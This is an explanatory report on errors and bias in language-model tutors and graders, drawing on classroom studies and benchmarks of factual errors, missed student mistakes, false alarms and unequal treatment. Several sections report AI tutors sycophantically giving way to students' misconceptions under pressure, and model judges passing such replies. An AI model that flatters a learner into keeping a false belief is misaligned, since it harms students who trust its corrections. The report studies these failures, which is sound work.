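# Safeguarding language-model tutors and graders in classrooms against wrong answers and bias

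## What can go wrong when a language model tutors or marks, and where can a safeguard act?

Schools and universities use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to help students with exercises, comment on their work and mark it. A *tutor* is a language-model system that converses with a student about a task, usually giving hints rather than answers. A *grader* is a system that gives student work a mark, with or without comments. Some products do both. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes one, a platform called StudyLabs, which gave statistics students in Munich points and a written explanation for each exercise in a mock exam.

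A teacher can still change a grader's mistake because it is on record, but nobody keeps a record of what a student wrongly believes about the subject after a tutor's mistake.

A short algebra example shows most of what can go wrong. A student expanding brackets writes 3(x + 2) = 3x + 2. The right-hand side should be 3x + 6, because the 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024) lists this mistake in a table of known algebra misconceptions, under "Ignoring distribution".

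### How a language model produces a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. After "3(x + 2) =", most of the probability should fall on "3x + 6", with a little left for other continuations. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same message from a student can produce a good hint one day and a poor one the next.

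The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous quantity of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text is fluent but not labelled true or false. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model learns patterns that recur everywhere, such as spelling, very well. A fact that appears only once, such as a stranger's birthday, gives the model no pattern to learn, but it produces a plausible date anyway. Expanding a bracket is more like spelling, so a strong current model should seldom get it wrong when asked directly. It is more likely to get one lecturer's preferred notation wrong, because that is closer to a fact that appears only once.

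Later training removes some of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a three-point penalty, "I don't know" is the better reply when that chance is below 75%. Developers who choose models by tests without such a penalty tend to favour models that guess, and a tutor built on one of those models will guess too.

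A tutor is more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Five terms cover most of what people change in such a system to make it teach better.

A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation. ChatGPT's study mode consisted of such instructions at launch, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that this would bring "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". Such problems are to be expected, because an instruction is more text for the model to continue from, so it changes the probabilities of possible responses without ruling any out.

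*Retrieval* is a search through approved course material for passages close to the student's question, such as the page of class notes on expanding brackets. A program then adds these passages to the prompt, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A teacher can also supply a *reference solution*, a trusted correct solution, so that the model does not have to work out 3x + 6 itself. StudyLabs, for example, sends the model the correct answer along with the task, the student's answer and the scoring guidelines.

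*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. Developers train it further on examples of the job, such as turns from real tutoring conversations, or on pairs of replies in which one is better. The new behaviour then doesn't depend on an instruction in each conversation. OpenAI planned to train study mode into its main models once it had learned from students what worked.

A *verifier* is a program, a second model or a test that checks a drafted reply before the student sees it. For algebra, it can be very simple. Substituting x = 1 into the student's line gives 9 on the left and 5 on the right, so the two sides are not equivalent. Checking a paragraph of explanation is much harder.

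### Wrong answers, missed mistakes and giving way

A tutor's reply contains a *factual error* when it states something false. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) sorts these errors by what the false statement concerns. It may concern the subject, as in "The 3 belongs to the x, so only the x gets multiplied." It may concern the exercise, as when the reply discusses 3(x + 4) when the exercise is something else. Or it may concern the student's work, as when the reply begins, "You wrote 3x + 5. Where does the 5 come from?" but the student wrote no 5. The algebra that follows can still be correct, so a check of the mathematics alone would miss this error.

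In the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), LearnLM, Google's model for teaching, drafted a message asking whether the student was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2. The supervising human tutor changed the 2 to a 3 before sending it. The correct answer is 3, so the unedited message would have asked about a mistake the student had apparently not made.

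A *missed mistake* may contain no false statement. If a student writes 3(x + 2) = 3x + 2 and the tutor replies "Good start! What will you do next?", the reply doesn't tell the student that the expansion is wrong. A grader misses the same mistake by giving the work full marks. Studies differ on what a tutor's reply must do to avoid being counted as a missed mistake. Petukhova and colleagues accept any sign, explicit or implicit, that there is a mistake, and score separately whether the reply shows where it is. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) uses a single judgment of whether the tutor both identified and located the mistake. "Not quite, have another look" counts as a missed mistake only under the second criterion, so two teams can report different rates of missed mistakes for the same tutor.

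A reply that corrects a student's answer may still miss the reason for the error. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) starts from the observation that students' errors in mathematics often come from applying a wrong rule consistently. A student who expands 3(x + 2) as 3x + 2 by multiplying only the first term will expand 5(x + 4) as 5x + 4 in the next exercise. A student who multiplies only the second term would have written x + 6 for the first exercise, and needs a different hint. Telling either student that the answer is 3x + 6 corrects only that answer. The paper therefore treats working out which rule the student is using as the tutor's key step, and checking whether an answer is right or wrong does not identify that rule.

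Suppose another student writes 3(x + 2) = 6 + 3x, which is correct, and the grader rejects it because the answer key has 3x + 6. This is a *false alarm*, an error reported where there is none. StudyLabs made a similar mistake on an exam question that asked what a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant for household income and holiday spending. Several students answered, correctly, that each extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euro more spending. The feedback marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure. Herklotz and colleagues think the likely cause was the supplied solution, which was meant to guard against a different kind of error but had "30 cents" in it.

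The remaining failure takes at least two turns. The tutor's first reply correctly points out that the 3 multiplies the 2 as well. The student writes back, "My notes say it's 3x + 2", and the tutor apologizes and agrees. This is *sycophancy*, giving way to a user's wrong view because the user holds it or insists on it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, distinguish it from ordinary factual error. The example shows why, since the tutor had already given the right correction.

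They also distinguish between kinds of pressure. A student might cite notes or a teacher, or ask the tutor to spare their feelings. The subtlest kind is jargon that is valid in another context. For example, the student might say they are working modulo 4, where only the remainder after division by 4 counts. There, 6 and 2 are the same number, so 3x + 2 is a correct expansion. It is still wrong on a school algebra worksheet, and a good reply would grant the point and return to the worksheet. A tutor can also endorse the mistake without any of these excuses.

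Kasneci and Kasneci trace part of the problem to training on people's preferences, which can reward smooth conversation over correctness. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) quotes a student who concluded that a model "doesn't want to prove you wrong" after giving it wrong worked steps and getting the same steps back.

Kasneci and Kasneci count a reply as sycophantic only if it confirms or substantially blurs a misconception after the student has pushed for agreement. A soft tone alone doesn't qualify, because they accept that tutors often should follow a teacher's conventions and that blunt correction puts some learners off. This criterion is not easy to apply, since a reply like "Lots of people would write 3x + 2 here" could be tactful or could be giving in to the student, depending on the next sentence.

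### Three forms of bias

A reply can be correct and still be unfair. The most obvious kind of unfairness is a lower mark for equal work. For example, two students in an algebra exercise each explain why 3(x + 2) is not 3x + 2. Both explanations are correct and equally complete, but one leaves out articles, as someone who learned English recently might. The grader gives that explanation three points out of five and the other four, so the student loses a point for English in an exercise meant to test algebra.

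Feedback and expectations can also change with who the student appears to be. Zhao and colleagues are concerned with tutors that vary their guidance, tone or teaching strategy according to a student's perceived background, and a first name alone can be the cue. Suppose a student wrongly answers 3x + 2. The tutor might ask a student with one name what the 3 does to the 2, but give a student with another name the finished answer and a cheerful word. Both replies are accurate, but the second student loses the chance to work it out. Adapting to a student is part of tutoring, and shorter sentences help someone who asks for simpler English. It is unfair, though, if the reply changes with the name when the work and the request are the same.

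The third form of bias appears in the teaching content. Asked for a word problem that uses 3(x + 2), a tutor might write about three mothers who each bake x + 2 cakes while the fathers build a bridge, which stereotypes men and women. A problem about three Thanksgiving dinners with x + 2 guests at each would be harmless in Ohio but culturally narrow in Jakarta, where students would have to make sense of an American holiday before they could start on the algebra.

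### Why students are poorly placed to notice

A student can't tell that "only the x gets multiplied" is false without knowing how brackets expand, which is what the student is there to learn. The tutor's error is hardest to spot when it matches the student's own. Some students in Shoufan and Esmaeil's survey recognise a bad answer because it doesn't make sense, but a student who believes that 3(x + 2) is 3x + 2 will find a reply that agrees sensible. *Check My Work?* (2025) points out that agreeable models may affect students unequally, holding back those who know least because they bring the most misconceptions for the model to agree with.

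Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can spot fairly easily, such as the rejected 0.3021 euro, from convincingly worded wrong explanations that "silently" introduce a false concept. Even an easily spotted error can mislead a student who was already unsure of the answer. The bracket student could check the tutor's answer by putting in x = 1, which gives 9 on one side and 5 on the other, or by going back to the class notes. But people check when they suspect something, and Kasneci and Kasneci describe tutoring as high in trust and low in verification. A teacher interviewed for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025) imagined a child responding "well, the computer said it" to a misconception from ChatGPT.

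How much harm these failures do is debatable. Kalai and colleagues, in passing, treat small mistakes in helping students study as less serious than overstating a lift's capacity on its sign. That seems right for a single mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci call sycophancy a safety issue because a tutor that systematically backs down just when a student needs correcting can leave a lasting misconception. They do not claim that every wrong reply is dangerous.

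### From the student's message to the screen

A safeguard can act at four points on the way from the student's line to the tutor's reply.

Before the model generates a reply, the system assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the exercise, the conversation so far, the line 3(x + 2) = 3x + 2, and perhaps a reference solution and some class notes. The system's builder controls nearly all of this. They can supply the correct expansion, and they can instruct the model not to invent errors in correct work, as Petukhova and colleagues do. Leaving out the student's name removes one cue to identity, though dialect and spelling remain. The builder can also decide in advance what kind of help is appropriate. *EduGuard* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming tutor that classifies each request before answering, so that a student who wants the whole assignment written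 is treated differently from one who has misunderstood a loop.

The model then processes the prompt, and its response depends on the training developers have already done. Fine-tuning is a safeguard that acts at this stage. Because it affects every conversation, it is well suited to correcting general tendencies such as giving way under pressure. Most schools have to use the model as it comes, although some companies let customers fine-tune theirs.

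A safeguard can check the model's draft before the student sees it, but only if the system holds the draft back and the student waits. Many chat products display the text as the model generates it, which leaves no time for a check. The tutor in *EduGuard* splits the draft into separate claims and looks for support for each in the course material. If too many claims are unsupported, it redrafts once, and if the redraft also fails, it refuses and gives the student some guidance. A person can do the checking instead, as the supervising tutor did in LearnLM's highest common factor example. Some of the teachers in *Don't Forget the Teachers* used models only for material that they could review before it reached students. Mistakes in the student's work that the model missed are harder to catch, because every claim in the draft may be true. The check has to compare the draft with the student's work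 and look for what the draft leaves out.

After a reply or mark reaches the student, safeguards can only repair the damage. The student may see a warning beside the chat window and go back to the notes, a teacher may read the log, or the student may contest a mark. Most bias also comes to light at this stage, unless somebody has tested for it before release, because it lies in the difference between replies. A *counterfactual audit* submits the same bracket mistake under different names and compares the replies, which no check of a single draft can do. The cakes and the bridge are exceptions because a reader can spot the bias in one draft.

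Developers increasingly combine safeguards from several stages so that the failure of one does less harm, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. It works only to the extent that the layers fail on different replies. Hossain and colleagues use a separate model as their verifier because a model that checks its own draft may share the draft's faults, and they acknowledge that two models trained on similar web text may share some too. A wrong answer key is worse, because if the teacher's reference solution mistakenly reads 3x + 2, the prompt, the draft and the verifier may all support the student's wrong answer.

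## How often do tutors state errors, miss mistakes or agree with misconceptions?

An error rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a tutor sends 20 messages while a student works through five algebra exercises. Two of the messages, both in the third exercise, contain a false statement. The student makes four mistakes. The tutor points out three of them, each in its next message, but the fourth, 3(x + 2) = 3x + 2, goes uncorrected for six messages while the tutor discusses other things.

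Two of the 20 messages were false, which is an error rate of 10% per message. One of the five exercises was affected, or 20% per problem. The tutor never addressed one of the four student mistakes, so it missed 25% of them. It also ignored the mistake in six of the nine messages it sent while one stood uncorrected, which gives a miss rate of 67% if a researcher counts only those messages.

All four figures are correct for the same conversation. The per-message rate is the easiest to improve without improving the tutor, because another 20 messages of greetings and praise would halve it to 5%. The rate per student mistake is probably closest to what a teacher wants to know, but it takes the most work to measure, since someone has to find every mistake in the student's work before checking the replies.

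Supervisors in the LearnLM trial found five factual errors in 3,617 drafted messages, but that count leaves out student mistakes that the drafts overlooked. Surveys of students often can't give an error rate because they don't record the total number of answers. In one such survey, in autumn 2025, Shoufan and Esmaeil asked 63 computer engineering students to describe errors they had met. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems concerned wrong or invented sources. These comments are useful for knowing what kinds of error occur.

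### Two counts from real lessons

The fullest count from a classroom comes from a German secondary school. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 children in grades 5 and 6 in December 2025 as they learned Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, a Google model that takes in speech and answers aloud. It also received images of the child's browser tab, and its system prompt included an instruction to help without revealing the solution. Each child had about 45 minutes. All of them tried to make a cat walk in a square, and 19 went on to steer a starfish with the arrow keys.

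The researchers labelled 1,170 of the tutor's turns about the tasks. They found a central factual error in 199 of them (17.0%), such as sending a child to the blue blocks for an orange block. Another 19.1% were imprecise or misled by leaving something out, and the remaining 63.8% were fully correct.

Missed mistakes were much more common. Jacobs and colleagues counted 603 error-related turns. The tutor failed to recognise an error in the child's program in 371 of them (61.5%) and clearly identified the error in 25.0%. The 603 turns include 48 false alarms, and without those the share of missed errors would be 67%.

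These figures are shares of turns, like the 67% in the algebra example, and a single error that the tutor kept missing could account for many turns. The study therefore shows that children spent a lot of time talking to a tutor that was missing what was wrong with their program, not that the tutor overlooked three in five of their mistakes. The rate ranged from zero to 82% between children and was at least half in 15 of the 23 sessions. In the session with no missed errors, 11 of the 15 error-related turns were false alarms.

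Before the lessons, one researcher tested the tutor without children on 24 Scratch projects, each with one typical error inserted. In this pilot, the tutor missed the error in only 8 of 51 error-related turns (15.7%). It made central factual errors in 15.3% of 124 turns, about the same rate as in the classroom.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that the adult had told the tutor what was wrong. Each pilot conversation opened with a neutral description of the error, and the researcher then asked where it was. The tutor seems to have been no better at finding errors on the screen in the pilot than in the classroom. It named the faulty block in 13 of the 51 pilot turns and pointed to the wrong place in 18 (35%, against 14% in the classroom).

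The children gave the tutor far less information. Their spoken messages had a median length of six words, and the most frequent was "yes". In one exchange the tutor asked about the nesting of some blocks, the child said yes, and the tutor confirmed a nesting that the screen did not show. The children also interrupted the tutor 220 times, and their microphones picked up 89 remarks or noises not meant for it. The researcher had used a studio microphone in a quiet room. The pilot ran on an earlier preview of the model and covered all eight tasks and subtasks, while the children reached three. Jacobs and colleagues could not determine whether the classroom errors came from the images, the speech or something else.

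The study was limited to one school, and the main coder had also taught the classes and run the pilot. A second researcher reviewed the coding, but there is no estimate of how often two independent coders would agree. Still, the gap between 15.7% and 61.5% is large enough to raise concern about how people test tutors. Adults who know where the error is and describe it in full sentences will get better help than the tutor's intended users.

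*GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (Jacobs and Kiesler, 2025), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, counted errors differently. It followed nine ninth-graders learning Python between December 2024 and January 2025. Their voice tutor used OpenAI's gpt-4o-realtime-preview and received the student's code and any error messages as text, so it did not have to read a screen. Of 416 feedback messages, 119 (28.6%) were incorrect.

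The error rate depended heavily on the kind of message. Only 2 of 19 messages explaining a concept were wrong, compared with 29 of 52 telling students whether their result was right and 16 of 22 meant to give the correct result. Part of the trouble was that the tutor tended to read code symbols aloud literally, although it was instructed to describe code in everyday language. The researchers noted garbled or nonsensical language in 69 messages, but at least 50 incorrect messages had no such problem.

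The 28.6% and the later 17.0% don't show that tutors improved, because the two studies classified errors differently. The Python study sorted feedback only into correct and incorrect, while the Scratch study had a middle category for imprecise statements. Adding that category to the central errors gives 36%. The pupils, tasks and models also differed. Both studies concern tutors that speak, and a typed tutor avoids at least the problems with microphones and spoken code.

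In both cases the students thought better of the tutor than the error counts justified. The ninth-graders rated its competence and dependability at 5.65 out of 7. Nine of the 23 younger children agreed that the Scratch tutor's answers were always correct, even after watching a video that said they might not be.

### How a student's own answer changes the tutor's

These counts don't separate sycophancy from ordinary error. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to ask the tutor the same question twice and change only what the student appears to believe.

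*Check My Work?*, published in June 2025, did this with 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers 57 subjects from history to law. Five OpenAI models answered every question in five versions. One version contained only the question. In two others, the student asked about a particular option ("Is it C?"), which was correct in one version and wrong in the other. In the last two, the student was unsure which of two options to choose, and only one of these versions included the correct answer in the pair.

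Models were more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer and less accurate when the student mentioned only wrong ones. The effect was largest for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family, which answered 68% of questions correctly without a suggestion. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 percentage points with a correct suggestion and fell by up to 15 with an incorrect one. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by about 8 points between the best and worst versions. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned more often than the older GPT-4o did (6.2% of cases against 4.4%). Small models matter because they are cheap, and at the time OpenAI sometimes used them for people without a subscription.

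A student's suggestion can strongly shift the probabilities a model assigns to answers. On the first question in the test, GPT-4.1-nano gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, B's probability fell to 1% and C's rose to 98.9%.

The experiment required the models to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't work through the question first, as real tutors can. They also weren't instructed to teach. The study is therefore better evidence that a student's guess changes a model's answer than of how often this would happen in a tutoring session.

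### What happens when the student pushes back

EduFrameTrap, which Kasneci and Kasneci published in May 2026, is closer to tutoring. It consists of 360 misconceptions, 60 each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. One language model wrote them and another checked that each was wrong at an introductory level. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor gives a second reply, which is the only one scored.

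The student opens with one of three levels of confidence, from "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" to "I'm pretty sure". Pairing each level with each of the three kinds of pressure already described: jargon, authority and face-saving, gives nine conversations for each misconception. Kasneci and Kasneci reported results for 252 of the misconceptions, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as tutors. The overall rates of giving way were almost identical, at 14.2% and 14.0% respectively, but they came about differently.

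| Pressure on the tutor | Example with the bracket mistake | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-place jargon | "But working modulo 4, isn't 3x + 2 right?" | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority | "My notes say it's 3x + 2." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Face-saving | "Please don't say I'm wrong again." | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The margins of error are two to three percentage points, so the differences on jargon and face-saving are real, while the two models are about equal on authority. A school mainly worried about anxious students would have had reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a university chemistry department might have preferred GPT-5.2.

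GPT-5.2 gave way to authority and face-saving in 16% to 20% of cases at every level of student confidence, so more assertive students did not get more agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way most often to hesitant students who used jargon, in 27.0% of cases, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% at the higher levels of confidence. In chemistry, it gave way to hesitant students in 22 of 42 cases. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that the plausibility of the jargon may matter more than how sure the student sounds.

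These percentages depend on labels from the same two models, which each judged every final reply and disagreed on 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's. GPT-5.2 found no sycophancy in its own replies, whereas Claude found it in 14.1% of them. GPT-5.2 was also lenient towards Claude's replies, so the gap probably comes mainly from how much softening each judge allowed before labelling a reply sycophantic, rather than from favouritism.

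Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 disputed replies themselves and ruled that 520 were sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned ten. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were overturned, the true rate of giving way would be above 20% instead of 14%. The sample is too small to show how far above, but it suggests that the published rates are too low by the authors' own standard.

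The 14% is also a rate per conversation in which the student pressures the tutor to agree, and EduFrameTrap systematically varies that pressure in nine ways. Most students don't beg a tutor to agree with them. How often a tutor would confirm a misconception in a real course depends on how often students push for agreement, which EduFrameTrap does not measure.

### Is softening a correction always a failure?

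Some replies that count as failures resemble what good teachers do. In one published example, a student believed that cells need oxygen only for breathing, not for getting energy from food. After being corrected, the student asked the tutor to confirm that the answer was basically right, adding, "I'm already feeling pretty dumb today." GPT-5.2 apologised and said that, in a general sense, the student was right that we need oxygen to breathe. As a judge, GPT-5.2 passed the reply on the grounds that it protected the student's self-esteem and kept the student engaged.

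The case for this view is serious. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research showing that feedback can sometimes harm performance and that its effect depends on how the teacher delivers it. A student who gives up learns nothing from a correction, however accurate it is. A similar argument supports deferring to a student's notes, since the student may lose marks if the tutor contradicts the lecturer over a convention.

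They answer that a tutor can be tactful without withdrawing the correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reply to the same student apologised for being blunt and called the confusion very common, then explained that breathing is only how the oxygen gets to the cells. They seem right in this case, because GPT-5.2's reply dropped the correction and wasn't noticeably kinder.

Appeals to authority are a less clear case. In another example, GPT-5.2 explained that in the standard model, a minimum wage set above the market level can leave some people without work. The student then said their notes stated that a minimum wage has no effect on employment, and GPT-5.2 replied that for the purposes of the course, this was the correct answer. The paper counts this as a failure. But economists disagree about the effects of minimum wages, and a student preparing for an exam has good reason to ask what the lecturer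 expects. A better reply would have said what the notes might be referring to and suggested asking the lecturer. Deferring to the notes was a fault only in that GPT-5.2 treated them as settling the question.

EduFrameTrap also stops after the tutor's second reply. A human tutor might let a distressed student's claim pass and return to it ten minutes later with an easier example, but this test would count that as giving way. Kasneci and Kasneci did not measure learning, so their results can't show whether such a delay does any harm. They say that the link from these failures to lasting misconceptions still needs testing.

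### Newer models

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer their developers' newest models, and the closest test of their successors uses a different task. In October 2026, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues published *TrussTutor-Bench*, which tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Engineering students learn to calculate the force in each bar.

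In this test, the student's solution was correct, but the student insisted that it was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key had all got a different result, and asked where the mistake was. A sycophantic tutor would point to a mistake that didn't exist. To separate sycophancy from inability to solve the problem, the researchers looked at the problems that each model had already solved by itself. On those, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution in 1.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with downloadable weights, did so in 50.0%. The pooled rate was 12.4% for the ten proprietary models and 34.6% for the three open-weight ones.

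Google's models clearly improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the correct work in 70.5% of all 200 problems, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 89.5% and Gemini 4 Argon in 98.5%. GPT-6 Astra reached 96.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 92.5%. So the best models of late 2026 can withstand a fairly forceful appeal to authority, at least when the answer follows from a calculation. This is encouraging for the bracket student with faulty notes, but it is weaker evidence for the student who feels stupid, or for economics, where a tutor has no calculation to rely on.

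This result calls for caution because the researchers used a single wording and ran each problem once. They also did not test the same correct work with a neutral prompt, so some rejections may reflect a general tendency to reject correct work.

### Why a high mathematics score doesn't settle the matter

A model can be good at solving problems but poor at diagnosing students' mistakes. Solving a problem requires one correct route to the answer, whereas diagnosing a mistake requires the model to read the student's work, notice where it departs from a correct route, and work out what rule the student was following.

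The truss results show that solving problems and confirming students' correct solutions are only loosely connected skills. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-best score, but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct student solutions under pressure. Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer (86.0%) but confirmed more. In a test of a different skill, Chen and colleagues found that models solved 65.7% of mathematics problems correctly. When given an example of a student's mistake, the models predicted the same student's wrong answer to a different type of problem only 40.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers train models to correct misconceptions, which works against imitating them.

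Finding a mistake in clean material is becoming easy for models. When Apostolakis and colleagues inserted one error into a typed truss solution with numbered steps and diagrams, every model identified the faulty step in at least 90% of cases. Models did much worse in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), where they struggled to locate a student's first error even with a reference solution. But the truss errors were of two kinds and nearly always sat at the same step, so a model could partly guess the location. Apostolakis and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on performance with real students.

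Real student work is messier, but messiness explains only part of the difficulty models have with it. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,030 images of schoolchildren's handwritten or hand-drawn answers. The questions came from teachers or from teachers' descriptions of the images. Many were purely descriptive, such as how many squares a student had drawn. Even on these, every model did worse when the student's work contained an error. Among students' answers to the same problem, the difference ranged from about 6 percentage points for GPT-5 to 10 for Llama 4 Scout.

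The gap remained in all four retested models after one of the researchers redrew 336 of the images neatly, so untidy handwriting did not explain it. A better explanation is that the models partly described what a correct solution would look like. In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares where the correct number was 9, and the model answered 9. Of the wrong descriptions of faulty work that the researchers could check in this way, between 29% and 35% fit correct work on the same problem. Lucy and colleagues think training may be responsible, since developers want models to produce correct mathematics and mostly train them on it. If so, training that raises a model's score on hard problems could do little to help it read a child's mistakes, or even make it worse at reading them.

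Questions about whether the student was right were even harder. Some models did barely better than chance on yes-or-no versions, and giving them a teacher's written description of the work helped only partly. Some models tended to overlook mistakes, while others tended to report mistakes the student hadn't made.

Missing mistakes and rejecting sound work trade off against each other, and the balance depends on how common mistakes are. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) shows this for an especially awkward case, in which a pupil's answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Asked for (−8) − (−5), a pupil might write that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the negatives make it −3. The answer is correct, but the same reasoning would also give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. In pupils' answers from Eedi, a mathematics platform, Gemini 3 Flash detected the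 flawed reasoning in 83.6% of 61 such cases and accepted 94.0% of the answers with sound reasoning.

The system would raise too many false alarms in a classroom, even though both percentages look good. Only 1.6% of the answers on the platform were right for the wrong reason, so wrongly flagging 6% of the sound answers produces about 4.3 false alarms for every real case. T5, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on pupils' answers, raised fewer false alarms but caught only 57% of the flawed reasoning. Making Gemini reason for longer slightly lowered its overall score.

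Teachers can reduce this risk before any model is involved by choosing the numbers in their questions carefully. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases because their numbers let a common wrong method reach the right answer. With (−5) − (−8) instead, the misunderstanding would have led to a wrong answer, which even a simple answer key would catch.

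## How far do prompts, reference solutions and course material keep a tutor correct?

A teacher can check a student's final answer against an answer key, and can also put the key in the tutor's prompt, along with instructions and pages from the class notes. These safeguards are easy to add because they change only the text the model works from.

### What an instruction can change

Suppose a teacher sets up a tutor for the exercise "Expand 3(x + 2)". A short system prompt might look like this:

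| Line of the prompt | What it is for |
|---|---|
| You are tutoring a 13-year-old who is learning to expand brackets. | Sets the role, and with it the vocabulary and length of replies |
| Discuss only this exercise and the algebra it needs. | Keeps the conversation on a subject the teacher has prepared for |
| Check the student's work line by line before you decide whether it is right. | Puts the reasoning before the verdict |
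| If the work is correct, say so. Do not look for a mistake that isn't there. | Reduces false alarms |
| Give one hint at a time and never the full solution. | Leaves the work to the student |
| If you are unsure, say so and suggest asking the teacher. | Makes an admission of uncertainty more likely than a guess |
| The correct answer is 3x + 6. Accept equivalent forms and other valid methods. | Supplies a reference solution |

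Only the last line gives the model information about the algebra. The other lines affect how it uses what it learned in training, so they can't help if it never learned the lecturer's notation.

The order of reasoning and verdict matters because a model generates its reply from beginning to end. If the reply opens with "Well done!", the model is likely to go on to explain why the work is right, even if it isn't. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) describes a prompt for writing corrections that puts the analysis of the steps before any overall conclusion. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on marking physics answers in which asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step reduced its marking errors. Switching to a DeepSeek model that reasons by default helped less and sometimes made the marks worse.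 Tutoring software also has to hide this reasoning from the student, since it will usually contain the answer.

Instructing a model to admit uncertainty helps only when the model assigns a low probability to its wrong statements, so it does nothing about errors made with high confidence.

Models also don't always follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B the same strict prompt, which told them to guide students with questions and respect academic integrity. When course rules limited how much help a student could have, the models gave away too much in 22.7% and 25.4% of cases, respectively. Both are small models from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

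### From solving to comparing

Without a reference solution, a tutor has to solve the exercise and then compare the student's work with its own result. If the prompt includes the solution, such as 3x + 6, the tutor only has to make the comparison.

Yeadon and colleagues measured how much a reference solution helps models mark work. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers to physics questions from school exams and university textbooks, first without a solution and then with one. With the solution, the average difference from the human mark fell from 13.1% to 8.3% of the available marks for GPT-5.2 and from 12.0% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Individual human markers differed from the majority mark by 5.1%. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, so the models might do worse with real students' work.

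Providing a reference solution improved grading only on flawed answers, where the error of the five models' average mark fell from roughly 19% to 8%. This is encouraging, because more accurate marks on flawed answers mean fewer missed mistakes. On the 652 answers that deserved full marks, the error was 7.9% without a solution and 8.4% with one.

But the models also followed reference solutions that were wrong. In another run, the researchers supplied solutions with a deliberate mistake, such as a flipped sign or a value ten times too large. Grading error rose to 24.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 38.1% for GPT-5.2, far higher than with no solution. The models often gave a correct answer almost no marks because it differed from the false reference. Teachers who supply solutions should therefore check them, since one mistake can affect every student's grade on that question.

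A correct reference solution can also mislead a tutor when the student uses another method. Suppose the reference solution to 3(x + 2) = 12 expands the bracket to get 3x + 6 = 12, then 3x = 6 and x = 2. A student who divides both sides by 3 gets x + 2 = 4 and then x = 2, which is correct and quicker. But the line x + 2 = 4 is not in the reference solution, so a tutor that compares the two line by line may report an error or steer the student back to expanding.

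*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a physics feedback system that gives the model an expert scheme for each problem. Students complained that the feedback adapted poorly to valid approaches outside the scheme, and about 20% of the feedback contained errors despite the scheme. In the statistics exam that Herklotz and colleagues studied, some feedback marked an answer wrong without allowing for the possibility that the student had used an intermediate value provided in the exam.

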